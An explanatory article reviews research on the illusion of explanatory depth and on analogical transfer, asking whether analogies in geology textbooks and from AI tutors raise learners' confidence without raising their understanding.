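# When explanatory analogies from AI tutors create an illusion of understanding

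## What an illusion of understanding is and how it is measured

An illusion of understanding is the belief that one understands something better than a test, or an attempt to explain it, would show. For example, a learner studying volcanoes might read that magma rises through rock "like oil rises above vinegar". The sentence feels clear because most people have seen salad dressing separate. But when asked why density matters, the learner can only repeat that oil goes up and so does magma. The learner has missed that magma is less dense than the solid rock around it, so the rock pushes it up harder than its own weight pulls it down. Without that explanation, the learner can't work out that magma will tend to stall where it reaches rock no denser than itself, and may well not notice that anything is missing.

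An analogy explains something unfamiliar, its target, through something familiar, its source. Here the target is magma in rock and the source is oil and vinegar. Teachers and textbook writers have long used analogies, and AI tutors now do too. An AI tutor is a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing, which a learner uses for explanations, questions and feedback. Developers usually shape such models partly through preference training, in which the model learns to produce answers that people, or another model imitating people, choose over alternatives. If the people choosing go by how clear an answer feels, it matters how often that feeling is wrong.

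In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding. He defines understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a pump can predict what it will do, repair it, or say what would happen if a valve were missing, and the more such questions they can answer, the deeper their understanding. The sense of understanding is a feeling that often accompanies this ability but sometimes occurs without it. Ylikoski takes from the psychologist Frank Keil the idea that this feeling works as a signal to stop. Nobody has time to understand everything fully, so people need some cue that they know enough. When the cue comes too early, the learner stops before understanding the material.

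### Rozenblit and Keil's experiment

In 2002 Keil and Leonid Rozenblit coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the form of the illusion that concerns how things work. They also devised the experiment that most later researchers have adapted. Participants first learn to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the training example, a crossbow, with pictures of what a person at 1, at 4 and at 7 could explain. Participants then rate how well they understand each item on a long list. In the version that *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes, the list had 48 items, including zippers and can openers.

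For four of those items, participants wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, linking each cause to the next, and then rated their understanding again. Next, they answered a diagnostic question that is hard to answer without knowing the mechanism. In a later version with a hand-operated air pump, the question was how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. After another rating, they read a short expert account and judged, in light of it, how well they had understood the item at the start.

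Ratings dropped strongly over these steps, and Ylikoski notes that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. In statistical terms, the effect is moderate. Gaviria and Corredor give an effect size of 0.49, which other researchers had calculated from two of the original studies. This means that the average rating fell by about half of the typical spread between people's ratings. When Rozenblit and Keil warned participants in advance that a test was coming, the drop was smaller, but "the illusion held", as they put it in a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the effect again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

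These experiments involved neither AI tutors nor explanatory analogies. Participants rated knowledge they already had, without being taught anything first.

### Why mechanisms more than facts or procedures

Rozenblit and Keil repeated the before-and-after ratings for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) summarises the results: the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and plots. General overconfidence would not produce that pattern, so something about causal knowledge in particular makes it hard for people to judge how much of it they have.

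Ylikoski sets out four explanations Rozenblit and Keil offered for the illusion. First, people mistake what they can see for what they know, as when they look at a bicycle, see how the chain drives the wheel, and think they knew it from memory. Second, people confuse levels of explanation. Someone who sees what a car's brakes are for feels a small rush of insight and assumes they also understand the brake lines and pads. Third, explanations have no obvious end. Someone trying to recall the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or doesn't, but someone wondering whether they could explain how a toilet works doesn't know beforehand what a complete answer would contain, so they can't check whether they have one. Fourth, people seldom have to explain mechanisms, so they have few past failures to learn from, whereas most people who say they can cook pasta have cooked it.

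Researchers have not settled how much each of these contributes, and there are other candidates. One is that people fail to separate what they know from what others know. Wilson describes an experiment in which people rated their own understanding of invented phenomena higher when they read that scientists understood them and that the knowledge was easy to access. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* applies this idea to search engines and AI, suggesting that people may count as their own knowledge whatever they could easily look up or ask for. Prior schooling also matters, as graduates in a study cited by Gaviria and Corredor overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own degree but not everyday ones. This suggests that people can remain confident about a subject they once studied after forgetting the details.

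Some of the effect may come from the wording of the question. "How well do you understand a zipper?" could be about what a zipper does or how its teeth lock. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 undergraduates. Some rated their general understanding, as in the original experiment, and others rated how well they understood the physical and mechanical workings. With the narrower question, the illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper.

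This is a serious objection to treating the illusion as evidence of how vain people are, but it is less reassuring for a teacher. A learner who says "yes, I understand" after an explanation is answering the vague question, and hardly anyone asks the precise one in ordinary conversation.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also had some participants list similarities and differences between the device and closely related ones before writing their explanations. They expected this to improve the explanations, but instead found a larger drop in ratings, mainly for the zipper. Participants gave their first rating before comparing anything, so the comparison could not have inflated it. Unless the groups happened to differ from the start, the comparison made participants less confident afterwards.

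*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* found that people lowered their estimates of how well they understood a policy after having to explain in detail how it would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Someone can give a long, fluent list of reasons without describing any of the causal steps by which the policy would work.

### When explaining one thing lowers confidence in others

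When people try to explain how something like a zipper works and then rate their understanding of it lower, the drop may reflect more than the gaps they found in that explanation. In Meyers and colleagues (2023), participants rated their understanding of six items, explained one, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the explained item and for the others, including items from a different domain. In two of the experiments, a control group copied out an explanation instead of composing one. Their ratings also fell, but by less.

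Wilson objects that the participants made all their second ratings on one page, which encourages them to compare the items with each other, and that the statistical tests never directly compared explained and unexplained items. In her own experiment, people explained six of twelve devices. She found the same pattern, but stronger, with ratings of the unexplained devices falling further than ratings of the explained ones. In a second experiment, some of the drop remained a week later, even for devices that had not appeared in the first session.

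Meyers's University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports six preregistered experiments in which participants rated their understanding of speedometers lower after trying to explain helicopters or zippers. The thesis proposes that failing to explain an item exposes gaps in people's understanding of it and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most things. One piece of evidence that these are separate effects comes from the quality of the explanations, which Meyers used ChatGPT to score. The further a person's explanation fell short of their initial rating, the more they lowered their rating for the item they had explained. Their ratings for other items fell regardless of the size of that shortfall.

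The thesis also has results that are less consistent with the 2002 findings. People did show the illusion for the plots of familiar films. When Meyers mixed common procedures in with the devices, the illusion vanished, so its size depends partly on what else is on the list.

A fall in ratings is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the first rating was. Part of the fall is a general loss of confidence. Part may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high ratings to be lower the second time even if nothing has changed, although that alone would not explain why ratings for procedures do not show the same fall. The standard experiment has another drawback for anyone interested in teaching. In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's version, participants finish by rating how well they understand the device after reading the expert account, and no test checks that rating. A learner who has just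 finished an AI tutor's explanation is in the same position. There is little reason to trust such a rating, because *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes overestimating what one has learned as the norm.

### Overconfidence, relative accuracy and misconceptions

The more direct method is to compare how well learners think they understand a topic with how well they do on a test. The researcher first asks for a judgment of understanding, which is a learner's rating of how well they understand the topic or their prediction of their test score, and then gives the test. This comparison yields two different measures.

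Overconfidence is judgment minus score, averaged over topics. With J for the judgment and S for the score on each of n topics, both on the same scale:

overconfidence = Σ(J − S) / n

Relative accuracy is the correlation, within one learner, between judgments and scores across topics. Writing J̄ and S̄ for that learner's averages:

r = Σ(J − J̄)(S − S̄) / √[Σ(J − J̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)²]

The correlation between a learner's judgments and scores is +1 when the two rise and fall together exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when the learner feels surest about the topics they know least. Suppose a learner studies five earth science topics, and both judgments and scores are out of 5.

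| Topic | Judgment | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Earthquakes | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Glaciers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Erosion | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Soil | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.6 | +0.4 |

Average overconfidence is only +0.4 because the learner's overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. Regardless of direction, the average error is 1.6 points per topic. The correlation between judgments and scores is −4.0 / √(4 × 5.2), or about −0.88. With one evening left to revise, this learner will go back to erosion and soil, which they already know fairly well, instead of volcanoes and earthquakes.

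Many researchers replace the ordinary correlation with a rank measure called gamma, which depends only on whether pairs of topics are in the right order. In the table, seven pairs have no tie, and the learner puts all seven in the wrong order, so gamma is −1. With so few topics, both measures are unstable for a single learner, so studies average them over many learners. Neither can be calculated for a learner who gives every topic the same rating.

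Both measures leave out what the learner believes. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. A gap differs from a misconception, which is a specific wrong belief about how something works that leads to wrong predictions. A learner who has no answer to the question about density has a gap. Another learner might conclude that magma rises because it does not mix with rock, as oil does not mix with vinegar. That learner will wrongly predict that magma just as dense as the surrounding rock would still rise.

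A learner can have any of these problems without the others. Someone who rates three topics 5, 4 and 3 and scores 3, 2 and 1 is overconfident by two points on each, but has the order right and knows where to start revising. Someone who rates them 4, 3 and 2 and scores 2, 3 and 4 is not overconfident on average, but has the order backwards. A learner who thinks that magma rises because it does not mix may also say "I'm probably wrong about volcanoes", rate the topic 1, and score 1. That learner has a misconception about geology but judges their own understanding accurately.

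Something that helps with one of these problems may not help with another. Suppose a failed explanation made the learner in the table less sure of everything, lowering each of the five judgments by 0.4. Overconfidence would fall to zero, but the correlation would still be −0.88, the learner would still revise soil before earthquakes, and any wrong idea about magma would remain.

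## How an analogy carries knowledge to a new subject

Only part of what people know about a familiar thing helps them understand an unfamiliar one. Salad oil is yellow, comes from olives or seeds, and floats on vinegar because it is less dense. Someone studying magma needs only the last fact, including the causal link between density and floating. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed rules by which people select the relevant knowledge when they interpret an analogy.

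She starts by arguing that an analogy depends on shared relationships, not on how many features two things share. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. It wouldn't matter to the comparison if both also tended to be cylindrical. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. All that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

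Gentner therefore separates attributes, which belong to a single object ("x is large"), from relations, which connect two or more objects ("x collides with y"). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as in "x collides with y, and this causes y to strike z". She claims that an analogy carries over relations and leaves most attributes behind. For example, Clement and Gentner (1991), in *Systematicity as a selection constraint in analogical mapping*, note that comparing an electric circuit to a plumbing system should not lead anyone to think that electric wires are hollow.

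### The solar system and the atom

Suppose a student who knows some astronomy hears that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system. The student first has to recall the source, the solar system, including how the sun and planets affect one another. The student then pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron. Gentner describes this pairing as if it came first, but notes in a footnote that the order varies, because people can also use the relations between objects to work out which ones correspond. The student then drops the objects' attributes and tries to keep the relations between them.

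| In the solar system | Kind | In the atom | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Object | Nucleus | Paired |
| Planet | Object | Electron | Paired |
| The sun is yellow | Attribute | The nucleus is yellow | No |
| The sun is massive | Attribute | The nucleus is massive | No |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | Relation | The nucleus is hotter than the electron | No |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Relation | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Yes |
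| The sun attracts the planet | Relation | The nucleus attracts the electron | Yes |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Relation | The electron revolves around the nucleus | Yes |
| The attraction causes the planet to revolve | Higher-order relation | The attraction causes the electron to revolve | Yes |

"Hotter than" and "more massive than" are both relations, so something else must explain why people keep one and drop the other. Gentner's answer is the systematicity principle: people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. One sign that relations are connected is that changing one changes the others. If the sun attracted a planet less strongly, the planet would move further away. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. The physics makes the connections explicit. For the solar system,

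F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R² = m(planet) × a(planet) = m(sun) × a(sun)

and for the atom, leaving aside the direction of the force,

F = k × q(nucleus) × q(electron) / R² = m(electron) × a(electron) = m(nucleus) × a(nucleus)

F is force, R is distance, m is mass, q is electric charge, a is acceleration, and G and k are constants. The same force acts on both objects, so the lighter one accelerates more and revolves around the heavier one. Neither line includes temperature. A student doesn't need to know the equations to make the right choice. Gentner assumes that a rough sense that force, mass and motion are related is often enough.

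The same preference applies when someone says "heat is like water" about a warm house in winter. A listener might know that a vessel of water has a lid and that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. Both facts have a counterpart in the house, but people take the one about the puncture from the comparison because it includes a cause.

By carrying over a connected system of relations, a student who had heard only that the nucleus attracts the electron can now infer that this attraction keeps the electron in its orbit. But the rules depend only on how relations connect, so they can generate false inferences as easily as true ones. Gentner treats judging their plausibility as a separate matter. In the solar system, for instance, mass produces the pull. A student who carries that over will expect a nucleus with an extra neutron to pull harder on its electron. It doesn't, because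 the neutron adds mass but no charge. The orbits also belong to an early model of the atom. In quantum mechanics, an electron has no definite path around the nucleus.

As evidence for the theory, Gentner describes studies in which people wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb". Relations dominated these interpretations, but not people's descriptions of the individual objects. The analogies people rated most apt were also those for which they had written the most relational information. This suggests that people judge an analogy partly by its structure, but it doesn't show that they learned more from the analogies they found apt.

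### Noticing an analogy and applying it

The astronomy student was given the comparison. Gentner suggests that finding one unaided is harder because a true analogy shares only relations with the target, whereas people can recall a similar-looking case from its objects. She and a colleague watched someone try to understand how water flows through a narrowing in a pipe. He first thought of water in a squeezed hose, which looks much the same, and only later of a train changing speed and of balls hitting walls. The cases that come to mind most easily also tend to explain least, because they share so much with the target that it is hard to tell which part matters.

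Transfer means using what one has learned on a problem that nobody taught. Noticing that an old case applies and working out how it applies are separate obstacles to transfer. Gick and Holyoak (1980) devised a way to measure them separately in *Analogical Problem Solving*, using analogies they wrote themselves. None of the experiments in this section involved AI.

Their target was a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays because surgery is impossible. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue on the way in, while weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of it, perhaps because they don't picture a ray as divisible. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found it, both with prompting, and more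 found it when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays".

Before attempting the problem, some of Gick and Holyoak's participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that a small group can pass but a large force will set off the explosives. The general splits his army into small groups, which march down different roads and arrive at the same time. In some conditions, participants then got a hint that the story might help with the rays, but the hint didn't explain how.

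| What participants had before or while solving the problem | Hint | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | None | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story, memorised along with two unrelated stories | No | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story, memorised alone | No | 41% of 17 |
| Fortress story, available to reread | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Fortress story, memorised along with two unrelated stories | Yes | 92% of 12 |

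These figures come from three experiments and include partial solutions, so small differences between rows mean little. The two groups that memorised three stories can be compared directly, and the rate was 20% without the hint and 92% with it. Poor memory can't explain the gap, since both groups had recalled about the same amount of the fortress story. Judging from their comments afterwards, perhaps only one of the 15 people without a hint had noticed the analogy and used it successfully. The groups were very small, but Bauernschmidt's later replication in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also found that the hint made a significant difference.

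When an AI tutor tells a learner that electric current is like water in pipes, the learner doesn't have to notice the similarity. This makes the lesson go more smoothly, but success during the lesson is weak evidence of how the learner will do a month later, with an unfamiliar circuit and no hint to think of water.

Even when a hint removes the need to notice an analogy, how well the analogy matches the problem still matters. In one experiment, some participants read about a general who splits up his troops to stage a parade for a dictator. His solution was described in almost the same words as the one in the fortress story, but he had nothing to destroy or protect. All of these participants were given the hint, and 49% found the ray solution, compared with 76% of those who read about the fortress. Gick and Holyoak also asked other students how likely each story was to make them think of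 the ray solution, and the ratings did not differ significantly. With only 17 people rating each story, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but the ratings gave little indication that the parade story would help so many fewer people.

Even the fortress story does not match the ray problem exactly. In the story, a direct attack would harm the attackers, because mines would blow up the general's army, whereas strong rays would destroy the patient's tissue. The parallel holds only if the solver ignores this difference and keeps the fact that a direct attack is ruled out. Dividing an army also differs slightly from dividing a ray, so the solver may have to add something the story lacks, such as several ray machines. Gentner assumes that the relations in an analogy are identical on both sides, because if they were only similar, that similarity would have to be defined by another,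 and so on without end. Gick and Holyoak require only that people can turn one set of relations into the other in a consistent way. Their version leaves more work to the learner and seems closer to what people had to do with the rays.

The analogy also narrowed what people considered. Not counting the converging rays, participants who read the fortress story proposed 1.17 solutions on average, compared with 2.12 for those given no story. Only 2% of the fortress group suggested protecting the healthy tissue, for instance by making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28% of the group without a story. Perhaps the fortress group stopped looking because they already had a good answer, which would be sensible here, but with a worse analogy, stopping early would leave people stuck with a poor answer.

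### Comparing two cases

People might notice an old case more often if they remembered it as a schema, a more general version of the case. For the fortress, the schema would be something like "when a strong force along one path does harm, send weak forces along many paths at once". Someone who remembers this schema doesn't need to recall the soldiers to apply it to the tumour.

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) first tried to get people to form a schema from one story. They asked participants to summarise it, or gave them its principle in words or as a diagram. According to *Episode 11* of The Learning Scientists, a podcast by psychologists who study learning, none of these did much to help participants apply the story to a new problem without a hint. Two stories with the same structure but different details worked better. For example, participants read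 about the fortress and about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once, and then described how the stories were alike. The more of the general solution their description included, the more likely they were to solve the ray problem.

A second example might still have helped by itself, without any comparison. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, gave two stories to two groups of 19 students and asked only one group to compare the stories. Without a hint, 47% of the students who had compared the stories found the ray solution, against 16% of the others. After a hint, the totals were 68% and 74%. Comparing the stories had helped students notice that they applied to the problem, but students who had not compared them did just as well once they were told.

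The gain disappeared in a second experiment, in which students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before seeing the ray problem. Without a hint, 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it, as did 10% of those who had not. After a week the figures were 7% and 6%. None of these rates is better than would be expected from people who had read no story. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got transfer without a hint after a week and a change of setting. They needed three stories instead of two, detailed questions that directed attention to the solution, and a slight rewording of the ray problem to bring out what it shared with the stories.

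The reason comparing cases helps is fairly well understood. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) explain that comparison makes the shared relations stand out, whereas people who study cases one at a time tend to remember them with all their details and later recall them when something looks similar. The effect also extends beyond puzzles. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) found in *Learning and Transfer* that novices learning to negotiate did better after comparing two cases than after studying the same two separately.

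To explain why magma rises, a tutor might present two examples together: oil floating on vinegar and warm air rising from a radiator. Warm air rises even though it mixes readily with cold air. A learner who looks for what the examples have in common therefore has to give up the idea that things rise because they don't mix, and is left with density as the explanation.

Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, combined 57 experiments containing 336 tests of learning. Comparing cases was more effective than the alternatives, with an average effect size of 0.50 across tests, or 0.60 when averaged by experiment. Some of those alternatives were weak, such as no teaching at all. The fairest test of comparison itself is against learners who studied the same cases one after the other, and there the effect size was 0.37.

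The advantage also varied considerably. It was 0.57 on immediate tests and 0.22 on tests on a later day, in line with what happened to the fortress story. It was larger for near transfer (0.52) than for far transfer (0.34), although the order was reversed in mathematics. Transfer is usually called near when the new problem has the same structure but different details, and far when the setting changes too. Alfieri and colleagues classified it by whether learners had to adapt what they had learned. Under that rule, going from a fortress to a tumour counts as near transfer, so 0.34 may overstate how far the benefit extends.

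Learners who looked only for similarities gained more (effect size 0.68) than those who looked for similarities and differences (0.28). When learners read the general principle after comparing the cases, the effect was 1.18. When they read it beforehand, the effect was 0.37, no better than when they weren't given the principle at all. The figure of 1.18 rests on 29 tests from a handful of experiments, so it may well shrink. Effects across the whole literature may also be slightly inflated, since conference papers reported an average of 0.28 and journal articles between 0.59 and 0.73. Alfieri and colleagues calculate that it would take thousands of unpublished null results to make the overall benefit disappear, which is stronger evidence that the effect exists than that its estimated size is right.

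Most of this research concerns case comparisons, which differ slightly from explanatory analogies. In a case comparison, the learner typically studies two examples of the idea being taught, such as two ways of solving the same equation. A learner given an explanatory analogy is supposed to know one side already and is expected to extract the structure from that side alone. People did this poorly with a single fortress story, but they had only just read it. They might do better with a source they have known for years.

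### Analogies in science texts

Science texts are closer to what an AI tutor produces, and experiments on them have had mixed results. In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel (1993) had people read about scientific concepts in either a literal version or one built on an analogy, then gave them multiple-choice tests. Those who read the analogy did better on questions that required an inference but worse on basic details. This pattern held across the experiments, including one that added a video to the literal version only, and was especially clear among people who knew little science.

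So whether an analogy appears to help depends on what the test measures. A quiz on the facts in the passage would have made the analogies look harmful. Structure-mapping predicts the gain on inferences, because a connected set of relations lets people work out things the text never states but doesn't help them remember a name or a number. Novices are also the people most likely to ask a tutor for an analogy.

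More recent results are less encouraging. In *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025) placed 37 statements from a college geology textbook, including the one about salad dressing, in six texts of about a thousand words each. Half of the 54 students read the texts with the analogies in those statements, and the other half read the same texts without them. All the students then answered five questions on each topic, designed to require an understanding of causes.

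The analogies did not improve scores. On weathering and on uplift, the upward movement of the crust, students who read the analogies scored lower, with effect sizes of just over 0.5. Both differences were borderline significant, and with six topics, one of them could easily be due to chance. The questions also covered each text as a whole, so a benefit limited to the points that had an analogy might not have shown up. This is still a poor result for a device meant to make causes clearer, especially since the analogies came from real textbooks.

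Griffin and colleagues point to the absence of mappings. Each analogy only likened the geology to some everyday thing, as most textbook analogies do. A mapping identifies which part of the source stands for which part of the target. When a teacher compares an equation to a pair of scales, for example, the equals sign is the pivot and the expressions on either side are the weights. Alfieri and colleagues cite cross-cultural research on teaching which concluded that analogies need this kind of cue, and they warn that without it students may learn something other than what the teacher intended. Donnelly and McDaniel's analogies may have worked better for other reasons, though, since the two studies used different texts and tests. An experiment to test whether mappings made the difference would have to give everyone the same analogies and vary only the mapping.

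### Conditions for transfer

The learner has to understand the source, not just be familiar with it. The research on zippers and toilets showed that people use many everyday things for years without knowing how they work. Someone who has often poured salad dressing may never have connected its layers with density, and would then have no causal relation to carry over to magma. This argument rests more on Gentner's theory than on any experiment that varied how well people knew the source, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong, since a learner can't transfer a relation they don't know.

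The case for stating the mapping is stronger when the learner gets only one analogy from a distant subject. About a quarter of Gick and Holyoak's participants who had memorised only the fortress story never found the ray solution, even after getting the hint to use the story. Gick and Holyoak also describe an earlier study of two river-crossing puzzles with closely matching structures. Solving one puzzle helped people with the other only when the experimenters explained how the two corresponded. But Alfieri and colleagues found that comparing cases worked about equally well whether the materials listed the key features or learners had to find them. Looking for what two cases share may already give learners some of the help that a stated mapping provides when they have only one case.

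Comparison has the best evidence behind it. The findings on timing also suggest that learners should see the cases first, then look for what they have in common, and only then learn the principle. Many explanations reverse this order. A tutor that starts with the principle and adds an analogy as decoration gives the learner little reason to work anything out.

The evidence for practice in applying the relation is less direct. Catrambone and Holyoak cite studies in statistics and algebra in which students who learned an abstract rule together with examples often used it on new problems without a hint. Those studies combined several kinds of help, so we can't tell how much the practice contributed. Catrambone and Holyoak themselves had difficulty getting any unprompted transfer after a week, which suggests that reading and comparing are rarely enough. For magma, practice could mean asking where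 it will stop rising, or what would happen if the rock above it were less dense than the rock below. The salad dressing doesn't directly answer either question, so the learner has to use the relation between densities.

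## Why a familiar comparison raises confidence

In the geology experiment that included the salad dressing comparison, textbook analogies did not improve students' test scores, but they may still have changed how much the students thought they understood. People cannot directly inspect their own understanding, so a student who has just read about magma and has to predict a score out of five must infer it from whatever signs are available.

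Learners judge how well they understand a text from signs that psychologists call cues. *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) draws on Asher Koriat's 1997 theory that these judgments rest on a mixture of good and bad cues. A reader might go by how long the text was, how easy it was to read, how interesting or familiar the topic seemed, or how much of it they expect to remember. These cues are all related to learning, but none depends closely on whether the reader can explain, for example, why magma rises. A lively passage can leave a reader with only a single vivid image.

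Trying to explain the process gives readers a better cue for predicting their score. Questions about causes test a reader's mental model, the inner picture people use to predict how something will behave. Readers should therefore check that model before predicting their score, for instance by asking themselves whether they could explain the process to another student or work out something the text doesn't state. Even a failed attempt is useful, because someone who gets as far as "magma is less dense than rock, so..." and then stops has learned that they need to study volcanoes more.

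Few readers do this unprompted. In the two experiments where Wiley and colleagues asked students what they had based their judgments on, nearly two-thirds named things like interest, familiarity or memory. Relative accuracy, which measures how well learners can tell which topics they understand best, averages about .27 in typical experiments on science texts. Griffin and colleagues add that people predict their scores on factual questions better than on questions about causes. We would expect this if they were mostly judging how much they will remember.

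Earlier research found a similar effect with pictures. In one experiment that Wiley and colleagues describe, students reading about lightning predicted higher scores when the text came with diagrams of the process or photographs of lightning strikes, but the photographs did not improve learning. In another, adding brain scans to a text about depression raised readers' judgments of their understanding but not their scores. Neither experiment involved analogies, but they show that adding something to an explanation can make people expect to understand it better without teaching them more.

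### Familiarity that belongs to the source

An analogy uses something the learner already knows, and that familiarity might help them learn but might also mislead them. ECR Hub's *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience* gives the example of comparing the Earth's crust to a layered cake. Students understand the cake and may assume that they also understand the layers of rock, which are far more complicated. The research project it describes, which the US National Science Foundation is funding from 2023 to 2027, includes most of the recent work on analogies and confidence.

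Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) tested this idea quite directly in an early study from the project, *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*. They took 28 analogies from geology textbooks and asked 76 students how familiar they were with the sources alone, such as blankets or floating ice cubes. The students then saw 28 sentences, each about a geological concept. Half of the students saw them with the analogies and half without. All the students rated, from 1 to 5, how familiar each concept was and how much they thought they would understand of a short text about it.

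Students' predicted understanding averaged 3.24 with the analogies and 2.62 without them. They rarely gave a 4 or a 5 to a concept without an analogy. Their ratings of how familiar the concept was also rose, from 2.03 without the analogies to 2.90 with them. The rise in familiarity is more revealing, because mentioning a blanket can't give anyone more past experience of geology. Some students may have rated the familiarity of the whole sentence, including the blanket, but that would be very close to the mistake the theory predicts.

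Students who knew the sources better also expected to understand the geology better, and this correlation was stronger among those who saw the analogies (.53) than among those who did not (.25). This fits the idea that students mistake familiarity with the source for familiarity with the target. But the rise in the ratings themselves is firmer evidence, because each group had fewer than 40 students and the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

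The sources of the analogies also varied in familiarity much more than textbook writers might expect. Most students gave the lowest possible familiarity rating to adding ballast to a submarine and to using a giant rasp. Analogies to such unfamiliar activities can hardly create false familiarity, but they can't explain much either.

A familiar comparison may also raise confidence because it is easy to picture. In Rozenblit and Keil's original experiments on devices, people were more overconfident about those with more visible parts. Griffin and colleagues point out that anyone can picture a boat sinking lower as it takes on cargo, but nobody has watched a region of the Earth's crust sink over thousands of years under added rock. In geology analogies, descriptions of the sources also score higher than descriptions of the targets on standard measures of how concrete words are and how easily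 people can picture them. A student who can picture the boat sinking may feel that they have seen the crust move. The experiments on analogies have not separated this effect from that of familiarity, since most everyday sources are both familiar and easy to picture.

### Judging single sentences

Before putting the salad dressing analogy and the others into longer texts, Griffin and colleagues tested them with a different group of students. None of the 61 had taken a college geoscience course. Half read 37 short statements with analogies, one at a time, and the other half read the same statements without them. For each concept, the students rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to understand a short text about it.

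The average rating was 3.45 with analogies and 2.96 without, a difference of about 0.7 of the typical spread between students. The effect size was between 0.44 and 0.90 for all six topics, and none of the 37 concepts had a lower average rating with its analogy than without.

The analogies made each statement about nine words longer and its grammar more complicated. Within each group, students gave lower ratings to statements that were longer and harder to read, so the added length and complexity should have lowered the ratings. Some other effect of the analogies outweighed this.

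The higher ratings reflect an illusion only if understanding doesn't rise along with them. That wasn't measured, because the students were making predictions about a text they had not read, and no test followed. A student who expects a text to be easier because it will compare magma to salad dressing may be right.

### Judging whole texts

The second experiment, with the six long texts, did include a test. After each text, the students also predicted how many of five questions they would get right. None of the questions mentioned salad dressing or the source of any other analogy.

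This time, the average predictions were practically identical with and without analogies. They were slightly higher with analogies on three topics and slightly lower on the other three. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as the effect for single statements.

Students were far too confident with or without analogies. On average, they expected to get 1.19 more questions right out of five than they did, equivalent to 24 percentage points on an exam. The analogies clearly widened this gap on only one of the six topics, weathering, where it grew from 0.23 to 1.07 questions, mainly because scores fell. A result on one topic is weak evidence that analogies widen the gap.

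Griffin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect on judgments disappeared. The statements that had analogies made up only about a quarter of the sentences, so the rest of the text may have mattered more. The analogies also added about 64 words per text, and students gave lower predictions for longer texts. Another likely reason is that the students in the second experiment had read the explanations, so they could base their judgments on how hard the reading had been. Those who saw single statements had little to base their judgments on except the statement and whatever it reminded them of.

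Analogies could still do harm even if they don't affect a rating at the end of a chapter. Students often read only the key sentences, which puts them in much the same position as the participants in the first experiment. If an analogy makes an unfamiliar concept feel familiar, they may not go back and read the section properly. A short answer from an AI tutor may also be more like a single statement than a thousand-word geology text.

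Even someone who reads everything may pay less attention to the few sentences after "like oil rises above vinegar." That could lower their score without raising their final judgment, which is roughly what happened with weathering and uplift. To test this, Griffin and colleagues propose tracking readers' eye movements and recording what they choose to reread.

### How an expert explanation can revive the illusion

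The overconfidence of 1.19 questions is also relevant to the standard experiment with zippers and toilets. After participants read the expert account, their lowered ratings of their own understanding return to the starting level and sometimes exceed it. Rozenblit and Keil took this as a sign that participants had read and understood the account.

Griffin and colleagues doubt that interpretation. If students overestimate their understanding of a textbook explanation by more than one question in five, people who have just read an expert account of a zipper may well overestimate theirs too. Trying to explain the zipper made them notice a gap in their understanding, and reading a polished explanation makes that gap less noticeable, whether or not they could now explain the zipper themselves.

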